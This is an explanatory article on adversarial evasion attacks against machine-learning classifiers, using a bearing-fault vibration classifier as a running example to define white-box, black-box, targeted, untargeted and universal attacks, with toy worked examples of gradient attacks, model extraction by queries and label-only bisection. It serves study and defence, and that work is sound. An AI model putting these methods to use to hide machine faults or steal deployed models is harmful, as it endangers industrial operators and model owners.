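# White-box, black-box, targeted, untargeted and universal adversarial attacks: definitions and practical relevance

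## How a trained classifier can be attacked through its inputs

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the most studied kind, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its input, such as a photograph, e-mail or sensor recording, often so slightly that a person comparing the two versions would see no difference. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers sort these attacks by what the attacker knows, what error the attacker wants and how many inputs a single alteration has to work on. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows at most its outputs. An untargeted attack aims for any error, and a targeted attack aims for one chosen error. An alteration may have to work on only one input, or on most inputs if it is universal.

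*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an evasion attack as an attack on the inputs of a model already in use. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.

### A classifier for bearing vibration

Bearings carry the rotating shafts of motors, pumps and turbines, and a damaged bearing vibrates differently from a healthy one. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, can detect the difference automatically. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Chen and Yan (2021) trained six neural network classifiers on recordings from Case Western Reserve University, the most widely used public data for the task. Each input is a window of 2,048 readings from a sensor that takes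 12,000 a second, or about a sixth of a second. The ten classes are "normal" and nine faults, each combining a location (inner ring, outer ring or ball) with a damage size (0.007, 0.014 or 0.021 inches). The least accurate of the six networks classified 99.43% of the test windows correctly. One of the six, designed by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2017) in *A New Deep Learning Model for Fault Diagnosis*, takes the raw vibration as input, so no engineer has to choose features first.

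For each window the network computes ten scores, which a final step turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest score. A window from a bearing with a damaged outer ring might score 0.97 for that fault, with the remaining 0.03 spread over the other nine classes. Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues (2026) report in *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* that most windows in bearing data sets get a fault probability close to 0 or 1. A high score does not protect against attack, because the network's output can be quite different for a slightly different window.

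Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class, so a score of 0.97 gives a loss of 0.03 and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6. During training, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters (the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes) and adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. An attacker can use the same machinery in reverse. Holding the parameters fixed, the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input: 2,048 numbers g₁, g₂, …, one for each reading. If the attacker then changes the readings by small amounts δ₁, δ₂, …, the effect is roughly

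change in loss ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₂₀₄₈δ₂₀₄₈.

Small changes are dangerous because this sum has so many terms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the readings run from 0 to 1, that every gᵢ has size 0.1, and that the attacker may move each reading by 0.01. If every reading moves in the direction that raises the loss, the 2,048 contributions of 0.001 add up to about 2.05. This lowers the score for the correct class from 0.97 to about 0.13, low enough for another class to overtake it. If the readings move up and down at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical change in loss is about 0.045. Each reading moves by the same amount in both cases, but the first has about 45 times the effect. Because the loss of a real network is not linear in its inputs, the formula is accurate only for small changes, and attackers usually take many short steps and recompute the gradient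 after each.

### What counts as a small change

The list of changes δ is the perturbation, and a norm measures its size. Most of the literature uses two norms. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), and the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. Perturbations with the same L2 norm can have very different L-infinity norms. Moving all 2,048 readings by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 0.45 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01. Moving one reading by 0.45 and leaving the rest of the window unchanged gives the same L2 norm, but an L-infinity norm 45 times larger.

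The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a working definition of an adversarial example: an altered input that lies within ε of a natural input and that the model misclassifies. Some authors also require that the model classified the original correctly, and others count any change in the predicted class.

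The budget has to be small because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, the definition assumes that a small change does not alter the true class. An answer other than "panda" is an error if the altered picture still shows a panda, but it may not be if the attacker has painted over the panda. For images, people can check this by looking. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts inspected examples of each attack and chose the imperceptible levels by majority vote. They chose 16/255 for the L-infinity budget, about 6% of the brightness range, and 2 for the L2 budget.

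No such panel could do this for a bearing, because people don't diagnose bearings by glancing at a sixth of a second of raw waveform. "Too small to see" is therefore not a meaningful limit. Chen and Yan conclude that the usual image and audio measures are "not applicable" to vibration, and propose treating the attack as energy that someone puts into the machine. Their measure is the base-10 logarithm of the signal's energy divided by the perturbation's energy, averaged over segments of the window. A value of 1 means that the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's energy, and a value of 2 means a hundredth. They call this the "cost" of the attack, although it rises as the attack gets weaker. It is essentially a signal-to-noise ratio, which is one of the measures they had just rejected. The energy interpretation is sensible for a machine, but it doesn't establish which values a plant would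 notice.

Ordinary noise is a better candidate for that threshold. In *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024) study structural health monitoring, the use of sensors to detect damage in bridges and similar structures. They want the budget to follow the normal noise level and the perturbation to preserve whatever engineers use to recognise damage, such as the peaks and valleys of a frequency response. *CITADEL* (2026), which concerns the detection of jamming in industrial wireless networks, sets its largest budget at the natural variability of the radio channel, because larger changes would stand out from legitimate ones. For bearings, this rule might allow quite large perturbations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Anti-Noise Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* that vibration from neighbouring equipment is inevitable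 in real plants. The amount presumably differs from one machine to the next.

The most careful perturbation budget of this kind comes from CERN. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a deployed network that helps operators align the crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. The network's input is a time series from two radiation monitors. Each monitor has its own budget, derived from the spread of its electronic noise. A further component moves both channels together, since a fluctuation in the beam would affect both.

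Fink and colleagues also show how easily software can misapply a budget. Before a window reaches their network, a program subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Altering one reading changes both quantities, and therefore every number the network receives. An attack applied directly to the normalised numbers can therefore produce a window that no permitted change to the real signal would yield. Bearing studies also rescale their data, and converting a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 back into a physical vibration requires the original range.

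### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were evading classifiers before researchers had a theory of such attacks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which a simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost one point for each word added to it. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A second filter, which took the spammer's best strategy into account, missed 93.

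In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows every parameter of the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then learns more about the filter by sending test messages and seeing which ones are blocked. They proved that a manageable number of tests is enough for some common filters.

Two groups independently began using gradients to attack classifiers in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, published in 2013 and posted online four years later, attacked malicious-PDF detectors that counted the keywords in each file. An attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove them without corrupting the file, so the attack used the gradient only to choose additions, up to a maximum number. Five to ten additions were enough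 to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector, which adds up weighted keyword counts. The gradient of such a detector is its list of weights, which is the same for every file, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the heaviest weight until it reached the limit, then moved on to the next.

Neural networks did better in these tests because their output was almost flat around many malicious files. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack could not get started. This should not reassure anyone, because the attack succeeded once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones.

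Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x, measured in the L2 norm, that makes a network f assign x + r to a chosen wrong class l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, typical changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The effect depends on the direction of the change, as in the sum over the 2,048 bearing readings.

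*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that linear classifiers also have this problem, which many readers had thought was peculiar to deep networks. The original measurements support this, since one linear digit classifier failed completely at an average change of 0.062 and a network with two hidden layers did so at 0.058.

### Threat models

All of these experiments fixed the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in advance. A statement of these conditions is called a threat model. Carlini and colleagues consider a threat model as necessary for science as for security, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false. For example, suppose a bearing classifier is claimed to "resist attack". An attacker who may replace the whole window can feed in a recording of a healthy machine. Every classifier fails against that attacker,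 but arguably none has made a mistake, since the recording does show a healthy bearing.

The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal, depends on all of these conditions, so no single rate measures a classifier's vulnerability. In the spam experiments, the filter of Dalvi and colleagues missed all 481 spam messages when every added word carried the same penalty, and 477 when longer words carried a larger one. It missed 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, though that test used a version of the filter that represented text slightly differently.

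The attacker's goal matters just as much. With ten bearing classes, there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another. Nine of them turn a fault into "normal" and may let a machine run until it breaks. Another nine turn "normal" into a fault and lead to an unnecessary inspection. The other 72 confuse one fault with another, and in many of those cases a technician would replace the same bearing anyway. A success rate that counts any wrong answer could be very high even if faults were rarely classified as "normal". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, states, "Attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model." Rates measured under different threat models should therefore not be ranked together.

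Sometimes the threat model includes no attacker. The CERN team is concerned about noise, and uses attacks to search for the worst case because random testing is bad at finding it. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. When attacks are used this way, it doesn't matter whether anyone could carry them out.

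Norm budgets, the usual limits on how much an attacker may change an input, are open to challenge as a model of security threats. Carlini and colleagues concede that they are "highly limited" as descriptions of real threats, but argue that a model which fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This inference assumes that realistic attackers are at least as capable as the imagined one, who can set each input value separately. If the classifier analyses a machine's vibrations, someone who has broken into the computer that stores the data may have that power. Someone who can only shake the machine's housing doesn't, because the metal and the sensor alter the signal before it reaches the classifier, so a classifier that fails against the first attacker may withstand the second.

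## How the attack settings are defined

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, which error the attacker wants and how many inputs a single perturbation must work on. These choices are separate, so an attacker who knows nothing about a model's internals may still want one particular error and a single perturbation that works on every input. The definitions are easiest to follow on a classifier small enough to check by hand.

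Suppose a monitoring system reduces each vibration recording to two numbers: x₁ measures vibration typical of a damaged inner ring, and x₂ measures vibration typical of a damaged outer ring. The classifier gives "inner-ring fault" a score of x₁, "outer-ring fault" a score of x₂ and "normal" a fixed score of 1, then predicts the class with the highest score. It therefore reports a fault whenever either number is above 1. For a recording with the values (1.3, 0.9), it predicts an inner-ring fault, which we assume is correct.

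### Which errors count as success

Let f(x) be the class that the classifier predicts for an input x, and let y be the true class. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and give the two usual goals:

- untargeted: f(x + δ) ≠ y
- targeted: f(x + δ) = t, where t is a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance

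In both cases the perturbation must stay within the budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For example, an attacker might start from the recording (1.3, 0.9), with changes measured by the L-infinity norm, the size of the largest single change. The smallest change that produces any wrong answer lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount. A change of 0.2 makes both equal to 1.1, and anything larger puts x₂ ahead. The untargeted attack then succeeds, but the classifier reports an outer-ring fault, so the alarm still sounds. To hide the damage, the attacker has to get the answer "normal" by bringing x₁ below 1, which takes a change of just over 0.3, about one and a half times as large.

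A larger budget would not by itself make the untargeted attack more harmful. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, consider it a misconception that an adversarial example should be as close as possible to the original. A real attacker, they argue, would use the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. In their formulation, the untargeted attacker maximises

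(highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the true class),

and the targeted attacker maximises

(score of t) − (highest score of any other class).

With a budget of 0.35, which is enough to reach "normal", the best untargeted attack moves the recording to (0.95, 1.25). There the inner-ring score is 0.30 below the outer-ring score and only 0.05 below the "normal" score. The attacker could have silenced the alarm, but the untargeted goal does not reward that.

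The choice of norm can change this result, even for the same classifier and recording. In the L2 norm, the outer-ring fault is still the nearest wrong answer, requiring a change of 0.28, compared with 0.30 for "normal". The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. By that measure, changing the answer to the outer-ring fault takes 0.4 and changing it to "normal" takes 0.3, so the smallest untargeted attack hides the fault.

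Chen and Yan describe the attacker's aim in machine monitoring as changing the output "from normal to faulty or vice versa". Hiding a fault is a targeted attack with t = normal. Causing a false alarm is an untargeted attack on a healthy recording, because every wrong answer there is a fault. Some goals fit neither the targeted nor the untargeted formula. For example, a saboteur who wants severe damage to look minor would accept any of the three 0.007-inch faults in the bearing data. The condition then becomes f(x + δ) ∈ T, where T is the set of acceptable answers. The untargeted goal is the case where T contains every class except y, and the targeted goal is the case where T contains only t.

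### How many inputs one perturbation must serve

So far the attacker has computed a separate δ for each recording. A universal perturbation is one fixed change v that the attacker adds to every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, coined the term and set two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − ξ.

Here P is a probability over inputs drawn from a distribution such as all natural photographs, and ξ is the share of inputs on which v may fail. (The original uses ξ for the budget and δ for the share of failures. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) uses ε for the budget, as here.) A "universal" perturbation therefore has to work only on most inputs, and ξ sets how many. For a targeted universal attack, the second condition becomes P(f(x + v) = t) ≥ 1 − ξ.

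The example now includes two more recordings, (0.8, 1.2) with an outer-ring fault and (1.4, 1.1) with an inner-ring fault. The table gives the L-infinity budget the attacker must exceed.

| Recording | Any wrong class | "Normal" |
|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0.9) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| (0.8, 1.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (1.4, 1.1) | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| All three, with one perturbation | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Lowering both numbers by 0.41 changes the classification of all three recordings to "normal". This is no larger than the change the hardest recording requires by itself, because all three have to move in the same direction. In the untargeted column, a change of at most 0.20 is enough for each recording individually, but a single perturbation for all three has to be twice as large. The smallest change that disguises an inner-ring fault lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which makes the outer-ring fault look even more like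 an outer-ring fault. The smallest perturbation that works on all three therefore makes them all look normal. If two of the three recordings are enough (ξ = 1/3), the required change drops to just over 0.20, because the attacker can turn the two inner-ring faults into outer-ring faults and ignore the third recording.

The definition of a universal perturbation covers new inputs from the same distribution, so fooling three known recordings isn't enough. Lowering both numbers by 0.41 hides any fault whose values are both below 1.41, but a recording at (1.6, 0.9) would still set off the alarm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore computed v from one set of images and measured the share it fooled in another.

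The choice of distribution matters too. An attacker who wants to hide faults cares about recordings of damaged bearings. If the distribution includes recordings of healthy bearings as well, v leaves them at "normal", and the formula counts each one as a failed attack. The formula also compares the new prediction with the old one, not with the true label, so a misclassified recording that v happens to correct counts as fooled.

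### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, X the features (the form in which data reach the model), f the kind of classifier and how it learns, and w the parameters that training produced. A hat marks something the attacker has to estimate or replace. The three usual categories then look like this:

- white-box: (D, X, f, w)
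- gray-box, in a typical case: (D̂, X, f, ŵ)
- black-box: (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ)

The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same three names, but it gives two different descriptions of white-box attacks. Both refer to "full knowledge". In their general account of attacker knowledge, Vassilev and colleagues list the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training). In their account of evasion attacks, they list the architecture and the parameters. The difference matters when, for example, an intruder copies the model file from a monitoring computer but never sees the recordings used to train it. The general account gives a known model with unknown training data as an example of a gray-box attack, but under the evasion account this attack is white-box.

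For evasion attacks, the second account is better because computing the gradient of the loss with respect to an input requires the features, architecture and parameters, but not the training data. Chen and Yan also include the dataset in what a white-box attacker knows, but their attack formulas contain only the parameters, the input and a class label.

Vassilev and colleagues include knowledge of any defence in the white-box category, so it covers adaptive attacks, which are designed to overcome a particular defence. They concede that the white-box assumptions are very strong, but justify them as a way to test a system against the worst case. Their black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the системa, but may be able to send the model inputs and receive its predictions. A gray-box attacker is in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, have data from the same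 distribution as the training data, or know which features the system extracts. In the example, knowing the features means knowing that the system reduces each recording to x₁ and x₂.

Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with zero knowledge. An attacker at least knows what the classifier is for, which reveals something about the training data, and must know what kind of change could affect the classifier. They give the example of a malware detector that runs each program and monitors its behavior, so adding code that never executes has no effect. Likewise, falsifying temperature readings does not affect a classifier that only receives vibration data.

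### Dividing up the black box

The term "black-box" covers too many situations to be informative on its own. Suya and colleagues divide it along four dimensions, the first of which is whether the attacker can query the model before the real attack. Someone who sends malware to a stranger's computer may get one try and never learn how the detector responded. At the other extreme, an attacker who has the model on their own hardware, locked inside an encrypted part of the processor, can query it without limit. Most cases fall between these, because services charge for queries, cap their number or flag suspicious activity.

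The second dimension is the feedback an attacker gets from the model. The model may return the confidence scores of all classes, the scores of only the k most likely classes (top-k), or just the predicted class. Attacks that use scores are called score-based, and those that use only the predicted class are called label-only, which NIST calls decision-based.

The difference is large even for the toy classifier. Suppose the attacker doesn't know its formulas but guesses correctly that every score has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. There are three classes, so there are nine unknown numbers. If the classifier returns all its scores, three queries are enough:

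| Query | Normal | Inner ring | Outer ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row gives the value of b for each class. Subtracting that row from the second gives each w₁, and subtracting it from the third gives each w₂. The attacker now has the whole model and can do everything a white-box attacker can. Many services return positive numbers that add up to 1 instead of raw scores. This hardly helps the defender, because the logarithm of the ratio of two of those numbers equals the difference between their raw scores, and these differences determine every prediction.

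*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) introduced this kind of attack, in which the attacker recovers a model by solving equations. As *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) with d inputs can be recovered with d + 1 random queries with high probability. For the 2,048 readings of a bearing window, the attacker would need 2,049 queries. The approach extends to neural networks, but these have far more unknowns, and the attacker may recover only an approximation.

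An attacker who gets less feedback needs more queries to do the same job. If the toy classifier returns only the winning class and its raw score, each query gives one equation instead of three, so the attacker needs at least nine queries and has to find inputs for which each class wins.

If the model returns only the class, there are no equations to solve, but the attacker can still find where the prediction changes. The attacker starts with the faulty recording (1.3, 0.9) and a healthy one at (0.6, 0.9), and queries the midpoint, (0.95, 0.9). The model returns "normal", so the boundary lies between 0.95 and 1.3 on the first coordinate. The next midpoints are 1.125 (fault), 1.0375 (fault), 0.99375 (normal) and 1.015625 (fault). After five queries, the attacker knows the boundary is between about 0.994 and 1.016. Each further query halves the gap, which is less than 0.001 after ten queries.

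This method, called bisection, finds one point on the boundary. In the example, the boundary between "normal" and "inner-ring fault" is a straight line, so the attacker can determine all of it by finding a second point, say at x₂ = 0.5. With 2,048 input variables, even a flat boundary requires 2,048 points to determine, and the boundary of a neural network isn't flat. Label-only attacks on networks therefore explore the boundary only near one input.

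The other two dimensions are the quality and quantity of auxiliary data, which the attacker has before the attack begins. Quality is how far these data overlap with the model's training data, in the inputs or in the classes. An attacker with the Case Western recordings has complete overlap with the training data of the classifiers that Chen and Yan trained on them, but at best partial overlap with that of a classifier that a plant trained on data from its own pumps. Quantity is whether there are enough data to train a useful surrogate, a model that the attacker owns and attacks in place of the real one. Suya and colleagues don't define "enough", but suggest that an attacker might require the surrogate's accuracy to be within a chosen margin of the real model's.

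Ready-made models complicate this scheme. An attacker who downloads a surrogate may have no data, yet still benefits from the data used to train it. Suya and colleagues record the attacker's data as zero and rate its quality by the surrogate's training data. They warn that suitable models may not exist outside the image domain, especially in security-critical areas. Their warning seems right for industrial machinery, where sensors and fault classes may be specific to one plant.

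The four dimensions give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. Several of the gaps are in realistic settings. Most attackers probably have plenty of loosely related data, but no attack in the survey assumes this. Only one attack was explicitly designed for top-k scores, though many commercial services return them. There is less reason to limit a bearing classifier with ten classes to top-k scores, so it may be more likely to return all scores or only a label.

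Transfer attacks build a perturbation on a surrogate model and then try it on the real one. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, notes that they usually count as black-box although they assume partial knowledge of the data or the model. Biggio and Roli call many of them gray-box for that reason. Once an author has used the scheme above to state the attacker's queries, feedback and data, the choice between "gray" and "black" makes little difference.

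### Black-box attacks can be targeted and universal

Some teaching material treats the attacker's knowledge as if it depended on whether the attack is targeted. eCampusOntario's *Adversarial Attack Types*, an open textbook chapter, states that a targeted attacker always knows something about the model or its data, so a targeted attack "can not be a black box attack". It adds that untargeted attacks are generally black-box.

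Both statements are wrong for evasion attacks. *GenAttack* (2018) is a counterexample to the claim about targeted attacks. Its attacker picks the target class but doesn't know the architecture, the parameters or the training data, and sees only the final confidence scores. Checking whether the output equals t takes no more knowledge than checking whether it differs from y. The claim about untargeted attacks is also wrong, since Chen and Yan ran theirs with full access to the models. The textbook's example of an untargeted attack is a form of data poisoning, so its statements may rest on assumptions carried over from attacks on training data.

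Universal attacks do not have to be white-box, although this is sometimes assumed. The original method needed access to the model to compute the perturbation v, but using v requires only addition, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stress. An attacker can also compute v without seeing inside the model. *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018) describes an algorithm that finds universal perturbations from predicted labels alone. *You Only Query Once* (2021) also builds them through queries and presents the combination of universal and black-box attacks as new, although the 2018 paper had already combined them.

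An attack on the toy classifier can be label-only, targeted and universal at once. The attacker subtracts the same amount c from both numbers of each of the three faulty recordings and checks whether the classifier labels all three "normal". It does at c = 0.7. Bisection between 0 and 0.7 then tries 0.35 (fails), 0.525 (works), 0.4375 (works), 0.39375 (fails) and 0.415625 (works). After 18 queries the attacker has a perturbation of about 0.416, close to the 0.4 that full knowledge of the model would have given. On a real network the attacker wouldn't know in advance which direction to search, so the attack could take far more queries, but it would not be impossible.

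### Terms with more than one meaning

"Targeted" causes the most confusion, because an older use of the word refers to the victim rather than the wrong class. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls an attack targeted if it aims at one particular input and indiscriminate if it aims at a broad range of inputs. A spammer who has to get one specific message through makes a targeted attack, while a spammer who can use any of many variants makes an indiscriminate one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its title with the NIST taxonomy, also defines a targeted attack by its focus on a single point or a small set of points, and treats the distinction as a continuous spectrum.

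Barreno and colleagues had little need for a word for the attacker's chosen class, because they restricted their analysis to two classes, harmful and benign, although the spam filter in their experiments had a third label, "unsure". With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so f(x + δ) ≠ y and f(x + δ) = t are the same condition. They instead distinguished attacks by the direction of the error. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, and an availability attack gets something harmless blocked. For a bearing monitor, these correspond to a hidden fault and a false alarm.

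Multi-class models created a need for another term, and *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced "error specificity". Biggio and Roli adopted it, explaining in a footnote that using "targeted" for attacks that aim at a chosen class would clash with the word's older use. They call an attack error-specific if it must produce one chosen wrong class and error-generic if any wrong class will do. Most of the evasion literature kept "targeted" for error-specific attacks.

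In practice, an attack can be targeted by class, by victim, or by both. An attacker who wants pump 7 to fail unnoticed has chosen both a victim and a class. If any pump in the plant would do, the attack is targeted only by class. If the attacker wants to discredit the monitoring of pump 7 through any misdiagnosis, the attack is targeted only by victim.

Vassilev and colleagues use both senses of "targeted" in the NIST taxonomy. In their discussion of evasion, a targeted attack makes the model predict a class that the attacker chose. Their glossary uses the older sense, defining a "targeted poisoning attack" as one that changes the prediction on a small number of targeted samples.

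"Universal" is also ambiguous, though less so. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a perturbation "doubly universal" when it also works on networks other than the one they computed it for, so "universal" can refer to inputs, to models or to both. NIST's glossary has the broader term "functional attack" for an attack optimised over a set of data instead of a single input. A universal attack also differs from an indiscriminate one, in which the attacker doesn't mind which inputs fail but may compute a new perturbation for each.

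| Meaning | Terms in use |
|---|---|
| One chosen wrong class | targeted; error-specific (Biggio and Roli) |
| Any wrong class | untargeted; error-generic (Biggio and Roli) |
| Particular inputs or users | targeted (Barreno and colleagues; Huang and colleagues); sample-specific (*Wild Patterns Reloaded*) |
| Any inputs or users | indiscriminate; sample-generic (*Wild Patterns Reloaded*) |
| One perturbation for most inputs | universal; a form of functional attack (Vassilev and colleagues) |

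### What the three axes leave out

In all the formulas, the attacker can choose any δ within the budget. Whether a real attacker can do this depends on their capabilities, which Vassilev and colleagues list separately from the attacker's knowledge. An evasion attack requires the ability to alter a deployed model's inputs, which they call testing data control.

Suppose that the attacker in the bearing example can add vibration to the machine but can't remove any. Even knowing every parameter of the classifier, the attacker can't get the recording (1.3, 0.9) classified as "normal" at any budget, because x₁ starts above 1 and can only rise. Getting the inner-ring fault classified as an outer-ring fault is still possible, but x₂ has to rise by more than 0.4, twice the earlier budget. A false alarm still takes only a small change, just over 0.1 for a healthy recording at (0.9, 0.5). This attacker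 can waste a plant's time but can't hide a failing bearing, and the labels "white-box", "targeted" and "universal" don't describe that limit.

Biggio and Roli build such limits into the attacker's problem. Each input value gets a lower and an upper bound, and setting both to the current value prevents the attacker from changing it. In the example, an attacker who can only add vibration has lower bounds equal to the current values. Other limits are harder to write as bounds, such as the requirement that malware still work after the attacker modifies it.

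Attackers also may not fully control how the input they send reaches the model. Barreno and colleagues point out that routers can alter network packets in transit and change their timing and order. Similarly, a sticker placed on a road sign to fool a camera has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. For vibration data, Chen and Yan mention both applying a force to the sensor and using a computer virus to rewrite the recorded data, but only the virus could set each reading separately.

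The definitions also leave out cost. The budget ε limits the size of the change, which may have little to do with what the attacker spends or gains. Barreno and colleagues instead assign a cost to every combination of input, true class and predicted class, for both the attacker and the defender. Under this scheme, making a classifier mistake one bearing fault for another could be worth nothing to a saboteur, however small the perturbation. Queries, computing time and the risk of discovery would also need to be assigned costs.

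These omissions affect the common view that less knowledge makes an attack more realistic. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "the most practical" because they use interfaces available for normal use. This is reasonable for a cloud service that anyone with an account can query. But a classifier on a plant's internal network may be unreachable from outside, and an intruder who gets far enough to query it may also be able to copy the model file.

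## What can be proved about how the settings relate

Some relations between the settings follow from their definitions, so they hold for every model. Researchers can use them to check experiments, because a measurement that seems to contradict one of them must have another explanation.

### Easier and harder goals

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so at any given budget the best untargeted attack succeeds at least as often as the best attack on any single target.

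Untargeted success gives only a weak guarantee about targeted success. With ten classes, an untargeted success means that the attacker can reach at least one of nine wrong classes. If the best untargeted attack succeeds on 90% of inputs, the best targeted attacks must succeed on at least 10%, averaged over the nine targets. The success rate for a particular target, such as making faults look "normal", could still be zero.

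A universal perturbation is also an individual perturbation for each input it fools. Hence

max over v of P(v fools x) ≤ P(some δ fools x),

where v and δ have the same budget. On the left the attacker chooses v before seeing the input, and on the right the attacker sees the input and then chooses δ.

Neither a universal untargeted attack nor an individual targeted attack always succeeds on more inputs than the other. In the three-score example with a budget of 0.25, one shared perturbation changes two of the three predictions, while separate perturbations can get only one recording classified as "normal". The individual attack does better when a flat boundary separates just two classes. Given a large enough budget, it can cause every input to be misclassified, but a shared perturbation moves all inputs in the same direction and can cause misclassification only for those on one side of the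 boundary.

### Why one perturbation can fool many inputs

The inequality doesn't show that small universal perturbations exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute them to the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Near an input, this surface is roughly flat. If n is the direction of the shortest path from the input to the surface and r is the length of that path, a perturbation v crosses the boundary if its component along n is larger than r.

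An attack on a single input can follow that input's direction n, but a universal perturbation needs a large component along the directions for many inputs at once. If those directions were unrelated, a vector of length L in d dimensions would typically have a component of only about L/√d along each.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions for many natural images and found that most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. A random vector of length L in a subspace of m dimensions typically has a component of L/√m along any given direction in that subspace. For an image with 150,000 values, restricting the vector to a subspace of 100 dimensions would increase this component from L/387 to L/10, or about 39 times. When they tested the idea on the image classifier CaffeNet, a random perturbation fooled it on about 10% of images, while one of the same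 length drawn at random from the 100 main dimensions fooled it on nearly 38%.

This is good evidence for the explanation, but it does not prove that every classifier has the weakness. For linear classifiers, universal perturbations have a limit. Adding v to an input changes each class's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the input, so the class that gains most keeps every input it already had. If a linear classifier predicts ten classes equally often, no universal perturbation can change more than 90% of its predictions, however large the budget. This limit may not protect a plant that uses such a classifier to detect faults, because the class that gains most may be "normal". Healthy recordings then keep their label, and every faulty recording can be classified as normal too.

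### Ordering what attackers know

Extra knowledge cannot lower the success of the best possible attacker, who can always ignore it, provided that the budget and computing power stay the same and the defender doesn't react. A particular algorithm that uses more knowledge may still do worse than one that uses less. For example, a gradient attack can fail on a model with masked gradients when a query attack succeeds.

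A defence that withstands the best white-box attacker also withstands every attacker who knows less, but a successful white-box attack doesn't show that a less informed attacker would succeed.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, formalize this idea by representing each kind of knowledge as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers the attacker's queries. One oracle dominates another if an efficient program can compute the second one's answers from the first one's. The parameters dominate the combination of scores and architecture, because anyone who has the parameters can run the model. Scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. The exact architecture dominates a list of candidates that includes it.

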